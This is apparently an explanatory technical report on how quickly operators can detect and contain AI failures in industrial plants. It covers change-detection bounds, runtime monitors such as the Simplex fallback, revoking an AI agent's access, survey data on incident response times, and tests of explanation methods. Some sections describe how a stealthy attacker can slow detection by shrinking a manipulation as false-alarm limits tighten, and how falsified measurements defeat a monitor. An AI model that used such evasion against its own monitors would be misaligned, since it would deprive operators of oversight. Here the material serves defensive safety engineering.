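Strictly, only the six stages before confirmation must fit into the process safety time, because the hazard is averted once the action has taken effect, whether or not anyone has checked. Fitting in confirmation as well is still useful, because if the check shows that the first attempt failed, the operator has some time left for a second.

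### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an operator contains 95 of 100 incidents in one minute and the other five in one hour. The average is 237 seconds. If the process safety time is 300 seconds, the average is below the limit even though five incidents ended in the hazardous event. If the operator never contained those five and left them out of the calculation, the average would fall to 60 seconds even though the record would be worse.

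It is more useful to report the share of all incidents contained within the process safety time and a high percentile of the latency, such as the 95th or 99th. Both figures should include uncontained incidents, with their latency treated as infinite. The 99th percentile in the second version of the example is then correctly infinite.

Missed cases distort detection times in the same way. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when the model starts making things up. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained invented material. The fastest detector's average delay was 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that average covers only the 24% of cases it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the whole remaining length of the text, the detectors' average delay was 56 to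 66 tokens.

Some of the theory already uses probabilities instead of averages. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower limit on the detection delay that can be guaranteed with a stated probability over a fixed period.

The average of *L* is the sum of the stages' averages, but its 95th percentile is generally not the sum of their 95th percentiles. If the stages are independent, that sum is usually too high, because they are rarely all slow at once. A storm or a cyberattack may well slow them all together, so the sum is a sensible starting point, though timing complete exercises is better.

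### Speed against false alarms

Unlike the other stages, detection has a mathematical limit on how short it can be, which comes from the theory of quickest change detection. In this theory, a detector receives a sequence of measurements whose probability distribution changes from normal to faulty at an unknown moment. The detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

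The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For each measurement *x*, it calculates how much more probable that value is under the faulty distribution *f*₁ than under the normal one *f*₀, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running score that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

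The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. In normal operation most contributions are negative, so the score stays near zero and only an unlucky run of readings pushes it up. After the change, it rises on average by *D* nats per measurement, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. *D* measures how much evidence of the fault one measurement carries.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden found how the two are related when false alarms are rare:

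$$\text{minimum delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Here γ is the average number of samples between false alarms. The delay is the expected delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable readings before it, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains. CUSUM achieves the best possible value by this measure, according to Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*.

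A detector might receive one sample a second, with each sample providing 0.05 nats of information. A sensor provides this much if the fault shifts its average reading by about a third of a standard deviation. If one false alarm a day is allowed, γ = 86,400 and the minimum delay is ln(86,400) / 0.05, or about 227 seconds. The minimum rises to about 295 seconds for one false alarm in a 30-day month and about 345 seconds for one a year.

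Because of the logarithm, cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 30 adds only 68 seconds to the delay. Tolerating more false alarms likewise saves little time. Even with one every hour, the delay is still 164 seconds. Better information shortens the delay far more, because doubling *D* halves it at any false-alarm rate.

The same choice arises with simple detectors that use none of this theory. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), a robot's safety system detected a stalled processor in about 2 milliseconds. It took about 2,010 milliseconds to report a faulty sensor, because the designers had set a 2,000-millisecond wait so that brief noise wouldn't trigger a report.

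### Where the bound stops holding

Lorden's formula applies to an idealized case with independent samples, a change that happens once and stays the same, and known distributions for both normal and faulty readings. A plant has plenty of data on normal operation but may have none on a failure that has never happened. Successive readings from a tank or a turbine also tend to resemble each other, so each adds less evidence than an independent reading would.

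In Itkin's experiment, with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound was about 1.3 tokens, and the fastest detector took nine times as long even in the cases it caught. Itkin attributes a factor of 4.5 to the detector's score, which used only a fraction of the information in its inputs. Neither recalibrating the score nor adding an input with new information helped. The experiment used text, so the factor may not carry over to plant data, but an operator shouldn't assume that a real detector will come close to the bound.

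A stealthy attacker can delay detection for longer. The formula contains a logarithm because the size of the change stays fixed as the operator tightens the false-alarm limit. Ramtin and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the limit and makes the change smaller as it tightens. The delay then grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. With a limit of one false alarm a day, such an attack can go unnoticed for a time on the order of a day.

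A slight manipulation usually does less harm per second, which partly offsets the longer detection delay. If the harm per second is proportional to the shift in the average reading, the same analysis implies that the most damage an attacker can do before detection grows with the square root of γ. Going from one false alarm a day to one a month would then multiply that maximum by about 5.5, but increase the detection delay for an ordinary fault by only 30%. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, a 2018 study of power systems, likewise found that strict false-alarm limits favour stealthy attackers. A fixed limit on the physical quantity itself, such as a maximum pressure, bounds the harm from a manipulated AI system without statistical detection.

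### Base rates

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate, as in the earlier generator example. The general formula is short. Suppose a detector classifies each minute of operation as good or bad. If a share *p* of the minutes is bad, it catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

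$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

If one minute in 10,000 is bad, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate will produce, on average, about one true alarm and 100 false ones every 10,000 minutes, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

False alarms can also add latency, so a detector with a shorter *t*<sub>detect</sub> can make *L* longer. Ten thousand minutes is about a week. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff spend more than eight hours a week on false ones, and a real alarm may have to wait. Staff who have learned that 99 out of 100 alarms are false are also likely to check the next one less urgently.

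This effect has long been familiar in computer security. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that a 1% false-positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared several techniques on ten simulated 36-hour periods of computer activity. Signatures, which match known attack patterns, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found no attacks, and the best technique, which combines several signals and weights them by rarity, found 49%.

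Operators can rarely look up such figures for industrial equipment. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems (ICS), studies seldom report detection delay or false alarms per unit of time. They mostly report scores such as F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Two detectors with similar F1 scores can have very different delays.

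### How containment works

#### Handing control to a simpler controller

The best-developed automatic method is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an AI controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that engineers trust. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright. It works as follows:

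1. Before deployment, engineers estimate the recoverable region, meaning all the combinations of angle and speed from which the simple controller can bring the pendulum back to balance.
2. A neural network normally runs the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, a separate monitor checks whether the pendulum is still in the recoverable region and whether the network's latest command has arrived on time.
3. If either check fails, the monitor disconnects the network and the simple controller takes over.
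4. The network gets control back only when the pendulum is close to balance. On an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the recoverable region, the limit for returning control is 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The monitor only checks where the pendulum is. It doesn't have to detect whether the network is wrong, so it doesn't need to accumulate evidence as CUSUM does. The simple controller doesn't have to perform as well as the network, because it only has to maintain or recover safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

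In 10,000 samples, the network's commands took at most 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, only 0.02 milliseconds less than the 4-millisecond control cycle. This measured maximum doesn't prove that a longer delay can't occur. Nesti and colleagues also acknowledge that one bad command could in principle push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Checking the predicted next state instead of the current one would fix this, but they left it out because computing time was limited and the problem never arose in their tests.

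The monitor must start switching to the backup early enough to allow for the time the switch takes. If a tank's level can rise by 2 centimetres a second and the switch takes 5 seconds, the trigger has to be at least 10 centimetres below the highest level from which the backup can recover. A slower switch needs a lower trigger, which narrows the range of levels in which the AI system can operate.

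Containment also depends on whether the monitor's measurements can be trusted. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, analysed AI control of mobile networks, where a control cycle lasts from 10 milliseconds to 1 second and many measurements come from customers' phones. If an attacker can falsify any *q* measurement channels, the monitor can guarantee safety only if removing any 2*q* channels would still leave enough measurements to determine whether the network is safe. For example, if one of three sensors measuring the same quantity is falsified, the other two still agree, but with only two sensors the monitor cannot tell which is wrong. In Al-Eryani's example network, three measurements that phones could not influence raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Where an operator places a few trustworthy sensors may therefore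 matter more than which detection algorithm it chooses.

Other designs intervene before the AI system's command reaches the equipment. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulates each action that a learned grid controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a conventional optimiser to set the next action for the local power network when the model's own uncertainty is too high. The second approach fails if the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

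A switch to the backup can also disturb other automated systems. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of AI in telecommunications, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out that control systems that each behave acceptably on their own can still conflict when they share resources. They found no unified method for checking such combinations while a network runs.

#### Revoking permissions and isolating the network

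An AI agent that works through software tools may have no simple controller to replace it, so the operator can revoke its permissions. An automatic rule or staff disable the agent's account, end its open sessions, cancel its queued commands, and check that new requests fail. Ending open sessions is easy to forget, and some systems accept an existing access token until it expires.

Network isolation is a cruder method, in which a firewall or switch blocks all traffic between the AI system and the plant. This works even if nobody knows which account the AI system is using, but it may also cut off data that the operators need.

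Neither method undoes what the AI system has already done. If it has set a valve to 80%, the valve stays at 80% after the account is disabled. Many industrial controllers keep the last value they received when they lose contact with the system above them, so isolation can leave in place the error that prompted it. With either method, a person or a conventional controller therefore still has to restore a safe setting, and *L* includes the time until that succeeds.

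The safe setting may itself worsen service. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes increasingly drastic fallbacks for power grids, starting with cautiously changing which power stations run, then automatic protection, and, as a last resort, deliberately cutting off some customers.

### A worked example: disinfecting drinking water

The plant in this example and all its figures are invented. An AI system decides how much chlorine to add to drinking water, and it starts adding too little. The treated water spends some time in a tank before it leaves the plant, so the process safety time, which runs from onset until the first unsafe water reaches the supply, is 15 minutes (900 seconds).

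Every second, a detector compares the AI system's dose with the dose expected from the flow and quality of the incoming water. Each comparison is noisy and yields 0.05 nats, as in the earlier calculation. Under the first design, a manager must approve any change of controller. Under the second, the plant switches automatically to a conventional controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow.

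| Stage | Human approval (seconds) | Automatic fallback (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 227 | 295 |
| Validation | 180 | 20 |
| Interpretation | 120 | 0 |
| Escalation | 180 | 0 |
| Approval | 240 | 0 |
| Action | 30 | 10 |
| Confirmation | 120 | 120 |
| **Total from onset** | **1,097** | **445** |
| Process safety time | 900 | 900 |

The design with human approval fails by more than three minutes, and it would fail even without the confirmation stage. If the time were counted from detection, the design would take 870 seconds and appear to pass. A faster detector alone could hardly make it pass, since detection would have to take no more than 30 seconds. The automatic design passes and also just meets the 50% rule of thumb. Its detection is slower because a false alarm now changes the dosing without anyone's consent, so the operator accepts only one a month instead of one a day. The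 20 seconds of validation are an automatic check that the sensors are working. Whether saving this much time justifies removing the manager's approval depends on the consequences of a needless switch.

The automatic design could still fail in practice, because the 295 seconds are an average for an ideal detector. A budget for a real plant should use a high percentile from tests. If the detector used only 1/4.5 of the available information, as Itkin's did, detection alone would take about 1,330 seconds and the automatic design would fail too. To guard against this, the operator could set the pump's own controller to reject any dose below a fixed minimum, which would limit the error from the first second. The minimum would have to be high enough for the dirtiest water the plant ever receives, so the AI system would have less room to save chlorine on cleaner days.

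## Surveys and field data on how fast operators detect and contain incidents

The stage times in the water-plant example are made up, and real ones for AI failures are hard to find. The nearest substitute is the data that security companies and training organisations collect every year on cyber intrusions into OT. Although an intrusion looks different from an AI failure, many of the same people respond to both and need the same permission to disconnect equipment from a running plant.

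### The SANS survey of 2025

The SANS Institute has surveyed industrial security staff since 2017. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 professionals, 183 of them at organisations headquartered in the United States. Energy was the largest sector, at 20%. The four most common roles were all security jobs, so the answers mostly reflect what security teams know, which may differ from what control room staff know. Acronis, a backup and security vendor, sponsored the survey.

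In the previous 12 months, 22% of respondents had at least one confirmed incident in their OT, and 55% knew of none. The other 23% did not know or were not allowed to say.

SANS divides an incident into three intervals: from compromise to detection, from detection to containment, and from containment to remediation, when the operator has restored normal operation. In the latency formula, the first interval is *t*<sub>detect</sub> and the second covers the other six stages. The report is inconsistent about where containment ends and remediation begins, because its timeline groups removal of the threat with containment but its text counts removal as part of remediation.

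The table gives the distributions for respondents who had an incident. Some ranges are merged, and the columns add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Time taken | Compromise to detection | Detection to containment | Containment to remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 27% | 25% | 13% |
| 6–24 hours | 22% | 40% | 24% |
| 2–7 days | 14% | 13% | 22% |
| 8–30 days | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| 1–3 months | 8% | 5% | 13% |
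| 4–12 months | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| A year or more | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Unknown | 13% | 8% | 8% |

Forty-nine percent detected the intrusion within 24 hours, and 65% contained it within 24 hours of detection. About one in eight took more than three months to contain it or could not say how long it took. Remediation was slower, with almost a fifth taking over a month.

These percentages come from only about 70 respondents (22% of 330), so even if SANS had drawn them at random, the 49% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Comparisons within this group are less reliable still. Christopher reports that regulated sites had about half as many safety effects as unregulated ones, but only about six incidents (8%) affected physical safety or reliability. The same caution applies to the finding that most organisations without an OT response plan took up to a week to detect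 an incident, while annual testing could cut this to hours.

The shortest range is also far too long for many physical processes. Six hours is 24 times the process safety time of the invented water plant, and SANS puts a containment that took five minutes in the same category as one that took five hours. The survey does show that people-led containment is usually slow by the standards of a chemical dosing system, since three quarters of respondents needed more than six hours after detection or did not know how long they had needed. An operator who relies on people to contain a fault within minutes is planning for a speed that few of these organisations achieved against intruders.

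AI failures could well take longer than that to detect, because security tools look for malware, stolen accounts and unusual traffic, and a model that gives bad advice through its normal channel produces none of these. They might be quicker to contain, because staff at least know where the AI system is and which account it uses, whereas an intruder may have spread to machines nobody has checked.

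### The 48-hour figure

The most quoted result of the 2025 survey is that operators contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours. Christopher lists it as a key finding but doesn't specify when the 48 hours begin. The security company Dragos interprets it as 48 hours from detection in its *SANS State of OT Security 2025*. This can't be right if the survey's distribution of containment times is correct, since 65% had contained the incident within 24 hours of detecting it.

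Counting the two days from compromise doesn't make the result much more plausible. Only 63% had detected the intrusion within a week, so for 60% to have contained it within two days, nearly all of those would have had to detect it within two days and contain it almost at once. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, a blog post on the same survey (Christopher, 2025), gives the figure as 55%.

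The report's reasoning may explain the confusion. Respondents detected nearly half the incidents within 24 hours and contained 65% within 24 hours of detection. Christopher concludes from this that incidents are on average detected and contained within 48 hours. But the respondents who detected incidents quickly were not necessarily the ones who contained them quickly. Based on the two distributions alone, the share that met both 24-hour marks could be anywhere from 14% to 49%. If detection and containment speeds were independent, it would be about 32%. The 65% is the better figure to cite, provided the text says that it measures time from detection.

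### Has detection become faster?

The 2026 edition of the SANS survey, presented in November, had 696 respondents. In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports that 34% of respondents had an OT incident in the past year, and that 41% of incidents were detected within 24 hours and 72% caused downtime. In *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, Muncaster (2026) adds that the longest shutdown lasted a year and that the share of incidents affecting safety rose from 8% to 13%.

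The rise in the incident rate from 22% to 34% is too large to be due to chance. But SANS more than doubled the number of respondents in a year, and a different mix of organisations could explain some of the rise. Better detection would also increase the number of known incidents, but detection was slower, which makes this explanation less likely.

The share of incidents detected within 24 hours is the only timing figure that can be compared across several survey editions. Security Magazine reported it as 51% for 2021 and 56% for 2022, and it was 49% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. These figures don't match the accounts that accompanied the last two editions. Christopher wrote in 2025 that detection continued to improve, but the share was lower than in 2022. *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, a page by Claroty, one of the 2026 sponsors, describes the latest result as the first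 slowdown on record, down from more than 50% in prior years, but the 2025 report gives 49%.

The latest drop may not be real either. The 2025 figure comes from about 70 respondents and the 2026 figure from about 240. If both groups were random samples from the same population, a gap of eight points would appear about a quarter of the time. The four figures are consistent with detection having barely changed since 2021, and perhaps having worsened a little, but they don't support the idea that operators are steadily getting faster.

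Other vendors' surveys show that results depend heavily on who conducts the survey. In October 2026 Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, published a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders. According to Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026), 58% had experienced a cyberattack that affected their operational environment in the last 12 months. This share is higher than the 34% in the SANS survey, even though SANS also counted incidents that did no harm. The two surveys evidently reached different people or defined an attack differently.

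### Incidents that nobody noticed

Survey respondents can report only the intrusions that someone has found. In 2025, 49% of SANS respondents had detection tools specific to operational technology (OT), and 13% said they could see every step of an attack from the office network to the physical process. The SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) says these gaps are largest near the controllers and process equipment, where any damage from an AI system with direct control would also occur.

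Operators tend to overrate their own security. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) describes a survey by the automation company Honeywell of more than 600 industrial security leaders, in which 88% called their OT security programme mature but 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. A programme is unlikely to be mature without a list of what it protects. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another survey, in which 68% of critical-infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset.

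Incident responders examine logs and machines after the fact, so they can often work out when the intruder arrived. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median time that intruders went undetected was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of the network, such as those that connect it to the internet. These devices usually lack standard monitoring.

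The comparable median in the 2025 SANS survey is about one day. Much of the difference probably comes from selection. Companies call Mandiant about serious or puzzling cases, including espionage in which the intruder is trying to stay hidden, while SANS respondents also count malware that a scanner caught within hours. Mandiant's cases also come from all kinds of networks, most of them presumably office IT. Neither figure is an estimate for OT incidents in general, but Mandiant's suggests that incidents someone is trying to conceal may go undetected for longer. *While OT security is maturing, risk is not slowing down* (Springer, 2026), an opinion piece by a marketing director at the security vendor Fortinet, also reports longer undetected periods, based on Fortinet's survey of OT.

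### How fast attackers move

Criminal groups often specialise. One breaks into a network and passes the access to another, which may steal data or install ransomware. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time Mandiant measured for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Physical damage would take longer than 22 seconds, because the second group still has to find its way to something valuable. But defenders have lost the useful gap between the first group's arrival and the second's. In 2022, a security team that took a few hours to check a minor-looking alert might still have removed the first group before the second one arrived. In the median case of 2025, the second group had access before anyone could have read the alert.

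There is less evidence on how fast attackers move inside OT. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, states that attackers using AI now target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement.

Network layout makes a large difference to how easily operators can detect and contain an incident. The SANS Institute, summarizing Dragos's 2026 report on OT incidents, writes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact on flat networks, where any machine can reach any other. On networks divided into separate zones, the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice and manage. Few networks are well divided, though. Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports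 that the security company Forescout found OT devices often shared a segment with other company equipment. An operator who wants to cut off an AI system on such a network may have to cut off other equipment too.

Uncertainty about who is in charge also causes delays. An instructor at the SANS Institute who worked at factories, substations, ports and other sites found that teams in real incidents and exercises often hesitated because nobody knew who led containment or who had the authority to isolate control systems. This delay belongs to the escalation and approval stages of the latency formula, which together took seven minutes in the hypothetical water plant. No survey has measured how long these two stages take.

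### Restoring the plant and running it by hand

Containment only limits the harm, and the plant may have to run without the affected system for a long time. Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore* gives several reasons why restoration takes so long in OT. After reloading a server from a backup, engineers still have to check the control logic, alarm limits and interlocks before they can trust the process again. They also have to restart interdependent systems in the right order. Many organisations have never verified that their backups match the plant's state, and their exercises tend to stop at containment.

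In the 2025 survey, about a third of respondents needed more than a week to get from containment to remediation. A fallback may therefore have to last for days or weeks.

The figure on manual operation that The IT Nerd cites comes from the 2026 SANS survey. SANS asked respondents whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without the central systems that supervise and control the plant. Zorz reports that 15% considered themselves fully capable and 34% partially capable, which leaves about 11% for other answers after the 40% who did not know. That so many did not know, the largest group, is worrying in itself. Because the other 85% includes these respondents and the partially capable ones, the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail. Among those who gave a definite answer, a quarter said they were fully capable.

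SANS also asked a smaller group of security leaders a related question, and they were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if the company's whole IT network were compromised. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated OT and 62% temporarily on manual controls. Zorz contrasts this with the practitioners' doubts, but the scenarios differ, because a plant that has lost its office network may still have its central control system. Whether or not the scenarios are comparable, the leaders had little evidence for their confidence, since only 14% reported routine technical testing.

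The manual-operation question is often a stricter test than an AI failure requires. If a model only advises staff or adjusts settings within a conventional control system, the operator can switch the model off and keep using that system, without anyone turning valves by hand. The 15% figure is directly relevant if the AI failure also takes down the central control system, or if the operator has removed the conventional controller that the AI replaced.

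Many operators also depend on a few people and suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe risk, and 58% expected that they would become unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

### How much AI operators use

Few surveys cover AI in OT, and most of those concern AI as a security tool. SANS first asked about AI in OT in 2024. *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024), a Fortinet-sponsored survey of over 530 professionals, found that 10% used AI in both their IT and OT networks, 19% were testing it in laboratories, 27% limited it to IT, and 33% neither used nor tested it. The report's summary describes the same 10% as using AI in their OT security strategies, so it is unclear how many of them used AI in or near the industrial process. Only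 12% had an AI security policy that covered both IT and OT.

The 2025 edition, sponsored by Acronis, asked instead about changes in the previous year, and fewer than a fifth of respondents had newly deployed or significantly expanded AI for anomaly detection or predictive maintenance. In the 2026 edition, co-sponsored by Claroty, Muncaster reports that 33% were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for possible staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats and anomalies in real time. These three results do not form a trend, because the 2026 question includes automation without AI and the 2025 figure excludes companies that installed models in 2023 and had not significantly expanded them since. *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026*, a survey report by the trade publication Industrial Cyber that the security vendor Nozomi Networks offers to its customers, also concentrates on cybersecurity.

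None of the SANS figures separates AI systems by how much authority they have, so a model that sorts security alerts and one that sets a chlorine dose could both count as AI in OT.

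## Experiments on whether explanations help operators

Operators have to work out what an AI system's alarm or recommendation means before they act on it, and explanations are supposed to make this easier. CISA and its partners list longer recovery and harder troubleshooting among the effects of AI that staff cannot explain, and the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply some explanatory information. Researchers have tested many explanation methods, but more often on recorded plant data than on operators.

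### Three things to test

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A tester can check this by changing the inputs that the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. The tester can also scramble the model's learned parameters, which should change a faithful explanation completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers gave almost the same result after scrambling.

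An explanation can also be accurate about the fault, meaning it points to the component that failed or that an attacker manipulated. Testers usually measure this by the component's rank in the explanation's list. A faulty sensor that comes fifth out of 50 has a rank of 0.1 as a share of the list. Testers have to know the true fault, so they mostly use staged attacks.

An explanation is useful if operators decide better or faster with it than without it. One measure is the time from the alarm to a correct decision. Testers should record the time for a wrong decision as infinite, as they would for an uncontained incident. Otherwise, hasty guessing will look like an improvement.

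Testers also need to know how often people rightly accept or reject advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's output, so testers can calculate both rates. Suppose an operator is wrong at first and the AI is right in 20 cases, and the operator switches to the right answer in 14 of them, or 70%. In ten other cases, the operator is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the operator keeps the right answer in four, or 40%. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will raise the 70% and lower the 40%. If the AI is usually right, the operator's overall accuracy may rise even though the operator accepts more of its rare, dangerous errors.

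### How feature attribution works

Most explanations for industrial models use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. In a hypothetical example, a detector monitors a water tank using a level sensor and an inflow meter. An attacker makes the inflow meter read too low, so the controller opens the inlet valve further and the tank starts to overfill. The detector's anomaly score rises from 0, its normal value, to 100.

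The attribution method measures how much each reading contributed to the score by replacing it with a normal value and running the detector again. Replacing the level alone lowers the score to 20, and replacing the inflow alone lowers it to 50. Replacing both lowers it to 0. The contributions depend on which reading is replaced first. If it is the level, the level accounts for 80 points and the inflow for the remaining 20, but if it is the inflow, each accounts for 50. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages over all orders and assigns 65 points to the level and 35 to the inflow.

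This explanation is faithful to the detector but puts the wrong instrument first, because the level sensor is accurate and the false reading comes from the inflow meter. It could still help an operator, who would be right to close the inlet after looking at the tank and seeing that the water is too high.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a real plant. With 51 sensors and actuators, the method would have to test 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, for each device. SHAP, the best-known software for this, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *ShaTS* (2025) instead groups the readings by moment, by sensor or by stage of the process. Grouping by stage in a six-stage plant requires only 32 combinations per stage, but the operator then learns which stage led to the alarm, not which valve.

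*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) and *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) adapt SHAP to identify falsified signals from nuclear reactors. Identifying an odd signal doesn't establish whether an attacker, a broken sensor or a normal change in operation caused it, and each of these calls for a different response.

### Tests on industrial anomaly detectors

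In one early evaluation, the sensors with the largest prediction errors correctly indicated the location of eight out of ten attacks, but the researchers had left out the other 22 attacks in the dataset. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran a much broader test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trying five detectors and eight attribution methods on 156 manipulations of a sensor or actuator. The manipulations came from recorded attacks on two water testbeds in Singapore, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and its sister system for distribution, and from faults the researchers created in a simulated chemical plant.

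The simplest method ranks sensors by how far each reading is from the detector's prediction. With the best-performing detector, it ranked the manipulated component first in 39% of the cases the detector caught, and in the top ten in 68%. More sophisticated methods, including SHAP, did worse when Fung and colleagues applied them at the moment of the alarm.

Much of the trouble came from the timing of the alarms. The neural-network detectors read the latest 50 time steps. If the alarm comes early, most of those steps still show normal operation, so the attribution method has little abnormal data to analyse. If it comes late, the disturbance has spread and many sensors look wrong. In one SWaT attack, someone falsified a chemical sensor's readings, which shut down a filtration stage, and the detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later. Only about a tenth of one detector's alarms came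 in the favourable period between too early and too late.

When Fung and colleagues chose the 50 steps that began exactly with the attack, the average rank of a method called LEMNA improved from 0.242 to 0.083 on one detector. In a plant with 51 components, that is a move from twelfth to fourth place. Operators can't choose these steps because they don't know when the attack began. Combining several methods gave the best practical results, especially 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, though operators of a fast process may not have that much time.

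Accuracy also depended on the attack. The methods were less accurate on small manipulations, which a person is least likely to spot unaided, and on valves that are either on or off. LEMNA was much worse when the attacker changed several components at once. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) addresses such attacks by modelling how components interact.

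Later methods have improved on these results. The standard way of replacing a reading can produce combinations that never occur in the plant, such as a closed valve with water flowing through it, and the detector's response to an impossible state is poor evidence about the real one. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) take the replacement from past moments when the rest of the plant was in a similar state, and test this method on SWaT. The table shows the average share of the responsible components that appeared among the top three or top ten, and its last row gives the share expected from random guessing with 51 components.

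| Method | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues (best version) | 54% | 69% |
| *ShaTS* | 39% | 60% |
| SHAP | 6% | 14% |
| Random guessing | 6% | 20% |

SHAP did no better than chance here, which should worry anyone who buys a product because it "includes SHAP explanations". Even the best method left the source of the anomaly out of the top three almost half the time. The 54% isn't comparable with the results of Fung and colleagues because they scored each attack once, at the first alarm, while Mishra and colleagues scored every stretch of abnormal data, which gave longer attacks more weight.

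The researchers also measured how early and how steadily the right component appears. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, a correct sensor first enters the top three after two minutes, and a correct sensor is there for five minutes in total. The method scores 0.8 for earliness and 0.5 for persistence. Their harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lower value, is 0.62. On SWaT, the new method scored about 0.50 and *ShaTS* 0.42. But the score measures earliness relative to the length of the attack, so a two-minute delay scores well in a long attack even if the tank overflows after one minute. An operator should compare the delay with the process safety time.

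SWaT is a small plant, and its recordings date from 2015. Researchers have developed many methods on the same few dozen attacks, so results elsewhere could well be worse. Mishra and colleagues also tested their method on data from a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors. They compared its output with experts' notes on past anomalies and with faults they had added to the data, and report that it consistently identified the right sensors. The furnace data are confidential, so this result is hard for others to check.

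### What happens when people use explanations

Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate sample attribution lists from 1 (useless) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components that omits the component responsible 5% of the time got 4.29 on average. At an error rate of 20%, roughly what the best combined method achieved on SWaT with one type of detector, the rating fell to 2.86, and at 40% it was 1.57. A list ranking all 34 components in the order to check them got 2.43, so these practitioners apparently preferred a full ranking to a shortlist that is wrong 40% of the time. However, the sample was very small, and the practitioners rated hypothetical lists rather than using them.

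Practitioners do want help with diagnosis, though. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggle to diagnose alarms. One barrier to using AI for diagnosis was distrust of vendors' technology.

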